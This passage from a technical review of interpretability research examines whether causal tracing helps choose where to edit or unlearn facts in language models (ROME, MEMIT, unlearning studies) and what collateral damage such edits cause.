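They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) could complete correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the fraction of the lost probability that this recovered. They then used ROME to edit the fact at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, the usual choice for this model. (The appendix lists layer 24 instead of 25.) They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

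For many facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and similar methods usually edit. But editing layer 6 worked almost every time. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

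These figures are limited because ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the result doesn't depend on this limitation. On rephrased statements, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, tracing added just 2.4 points. Results were also similar with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points.

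Inserting a false answer may be the wrong test, since it doesn't require removing the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task. For each, they used ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows the share of variance in edit success that tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, for the editing method where tracing helped most.

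| Variant | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

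Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the design of causal tracing by using a noisy subject and the true answer. The effect was statistically reliable but small, it appeared only with fine-tuning, and the task has little practical use. The result for fact erasure is more informative, because knowing where a fact is should be especially helpful for removing it.

Causal tracing did help show which token to edit. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as the tracing maps suggest. They note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for this too.

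### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can change the model's answer without changing the layers that support the original answer. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the logit of "Seattle" and nothing to that of "Paris". If someone edits layer 6 so that it adds 9 to "Paris", the model answers "Paris" by a margin of 4. Layers 16 to 20 still add 5 to "Seattle", and adding 9 to "Paris" in those layers instead would have worked equally well.

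Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but it doesn't explain why the choice of layer matters so little when later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

A successful edit therefore shows that changing a location can control the model's answer, but not that the fact was stored there. A failed edit doesn't show that the fact is somewhere else. If two layers each add 5 to the logit of "Seattle" and the next most likely city has a logit of 3, erasing one layer's contribution leaves "Seattle" ahead by 2, even though that layer supplied half of its logit. An edit can also fail because the editing method is crude. The knowledge-neuron edits in CounterFact rarely worked, but the neurons may still contribute to the fact, as suppressing them had shown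 in BERT.

To use edits as evidence of where a model represents a fact, a researcher has to compare them with equally large edits elsewhere in the model. The researcher also has to check what remains of the original fact, as well as what the model answers after the edit.

### Deleting a fact instead of outweighing it

Information that survives an edit matters most in unlearning, which aims to remove private or dangerous information from a model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing and attribution patching choose the wrong components for this. Both methods measure effects on the output, so they tend to select the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. If an edit changes only these components, the fact remains in the residual stream, and another prompt may elicit it.

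They therefore looked for the layers that first add the fact to the stream. One of their datasets records which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays. They trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, where answers don't fall into a few categories, they used path patching to find the MLP blocks whose outputs feed the components that extract the answer. They then fine-tuned only the chosen blocks in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model, components chosen by causal tracing, and random components. The localised and random choices had the same number of trainable parameters.

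When the edits changed which sport a model gave for 16 or 64 athletes, edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the others, by more than 40 percentage points. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy on the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the edits guided by causal tracing.

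The multiple-choice result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on how the layers were chosen. The probe result partly follows from the method, since the researchers used probes to select the layers. The relearning result comes from a single task. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned the facts, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every player of one game, most choices of components did about equally well.

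In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They used questions about invented authors and had two models forget a tenth of them. They used each of three existing methods to choose 10% of the neurons' output vectors to change. Changing a random 10% balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods. It scored 0.529 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.525 for the best method, and 0.582 in OLMo 2 7B, against 0.542.

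The methods might have chosen the wrong location, so Lee and colleagues also trained a model in which they knew the right one. They taught it about a set of authors by training only a random 10% of the output vectors, then made it forget those authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. They compared the two choices across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). For example, with one method in Llama, the correct vectors scored 0.619 and the wrong ones 0.625.

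They then trained the vectors directly to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen those authors. The wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones. This is possible because an MLP block's output is a sum, and a random tenth of the vectors includes some in nearly every block, so changes to these can cancel what the others add.

Boglioni and colleagues also knew where their models had learned the information, but found that the location helps. They changed only the correct weights, using a simple gradient method. This removed the personal details more effectively than the best existing methods, and it withstood attacks designed to recover them. The same attacks often recovered details that the existing methods seemed to have removed, judging by the models' answers.

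The two results are compatible if the location matters little for suppressing an answer but more for erasing the fact behind it. Lee and colleagues mainly measured what the models could still produce, without retraining them to recover the lost answers. They also compared the correct region with a random one of the same size, while Boglioni and colleagues compared changing the correct weights with other unlearning methods. Some of the advantage that Boglioni and colleagues found may come from changing fewer weights.

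Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied facts that two models learned in ordinary training. By checking which words the vectors in the models' weights promote, they identified some that encode specific concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

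### The evidence from 2026

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a further reason not to choose a layer by tracing a single prompt. It traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only examples, but a method whose result changes with the wording can't identify the one layer where a model stores the fact.

Tracing effects averaged over many facts sometimes still predict which layers can be edited successfully. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with causal tracing in both models,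 so poor tracing doesn't explain the difference. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because the correlation is across layers, not single facts.

Editing methods still use tracing in this way. *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined tracing effect in each model, but adds constraints to protect other knowledge because the weights in these layers don't store facts in isolation. Newer evidence also supports the choice of token. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that edits at the subject's last token removed knowledge about a person or thing more precisely than edits at the last token of the prompt.

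*Where Identity Lives* (2026), which supports localisation, made models that process images and text forget particular people. Because a layer that takes part in recall may not be a good place to edit, it combined causal tracing with tests that transplant weights between models and measure interference. The MLP layers chosen this way were important for making a model forget one person but not others, and the method used no training data about the people to be remembered.

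*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that further training moves circuits, so even a circuit correctly located beforehand is a poor guide to which parameters to update. The problem was worse for skills that depend on attention than for factual knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP blocks.

Tracing is currently a reasonable way to choose a range of layers to try, but no good evidence shows that it can identify the best layer for a given fact. The evidence that location matters is stronger for deletion, but it comes largely from models with injected facts and from lookup layers that researchers identified by hand.

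### What edits do to other facts

An edit in the right place can still damage other facts. In Meng and colleagues' tests of GPT-J on CounterFact, the model favored the true answer over the inserted one for 83.0% of similar subjects before editing, 78.9% after ROME, and 10.3% after unrestricted fine-tuning. Tests on randomly chosen facts miss most of this damage because it falls mainly on subjects that resemble the edited one. On a dataset with unrelated facts as controls, every method Meng and colleagues tried seemed almost harmless.

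The tracing effect barely helps predict this damage. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the choice of layer explained 1.1% of the variance in how much a ROME edit affected similar subjects, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 1.5%. Guo and colleagues found slightly fewer errors on similar subjects when they edited the lookup layers than with other choices of what to edit.

Edits can also change other facts about the same subject. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. ROME left the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, unchanged, while two other editing methods changed his to medicine too. Hase and colleagues measured drift in the model's descriptions of the edited subject by how much the edit lowered the probability of the descriptions it had generated before. Editing later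 layers generally caused less drift, but edits to earlier layers were more successful. The best layer to edit therefore depends partly on which kind of damage one wants to avoid.

Small effects add up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then broke down abruptly.

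The damage an edit does also depends on how the model stores its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that kept different knowledge more separate could forget the target information with less harm to the rest. Different tasks often share components. If two facts likewise share the same weights, finding those weights precisely will not make it possible to delete one without affecting the other.
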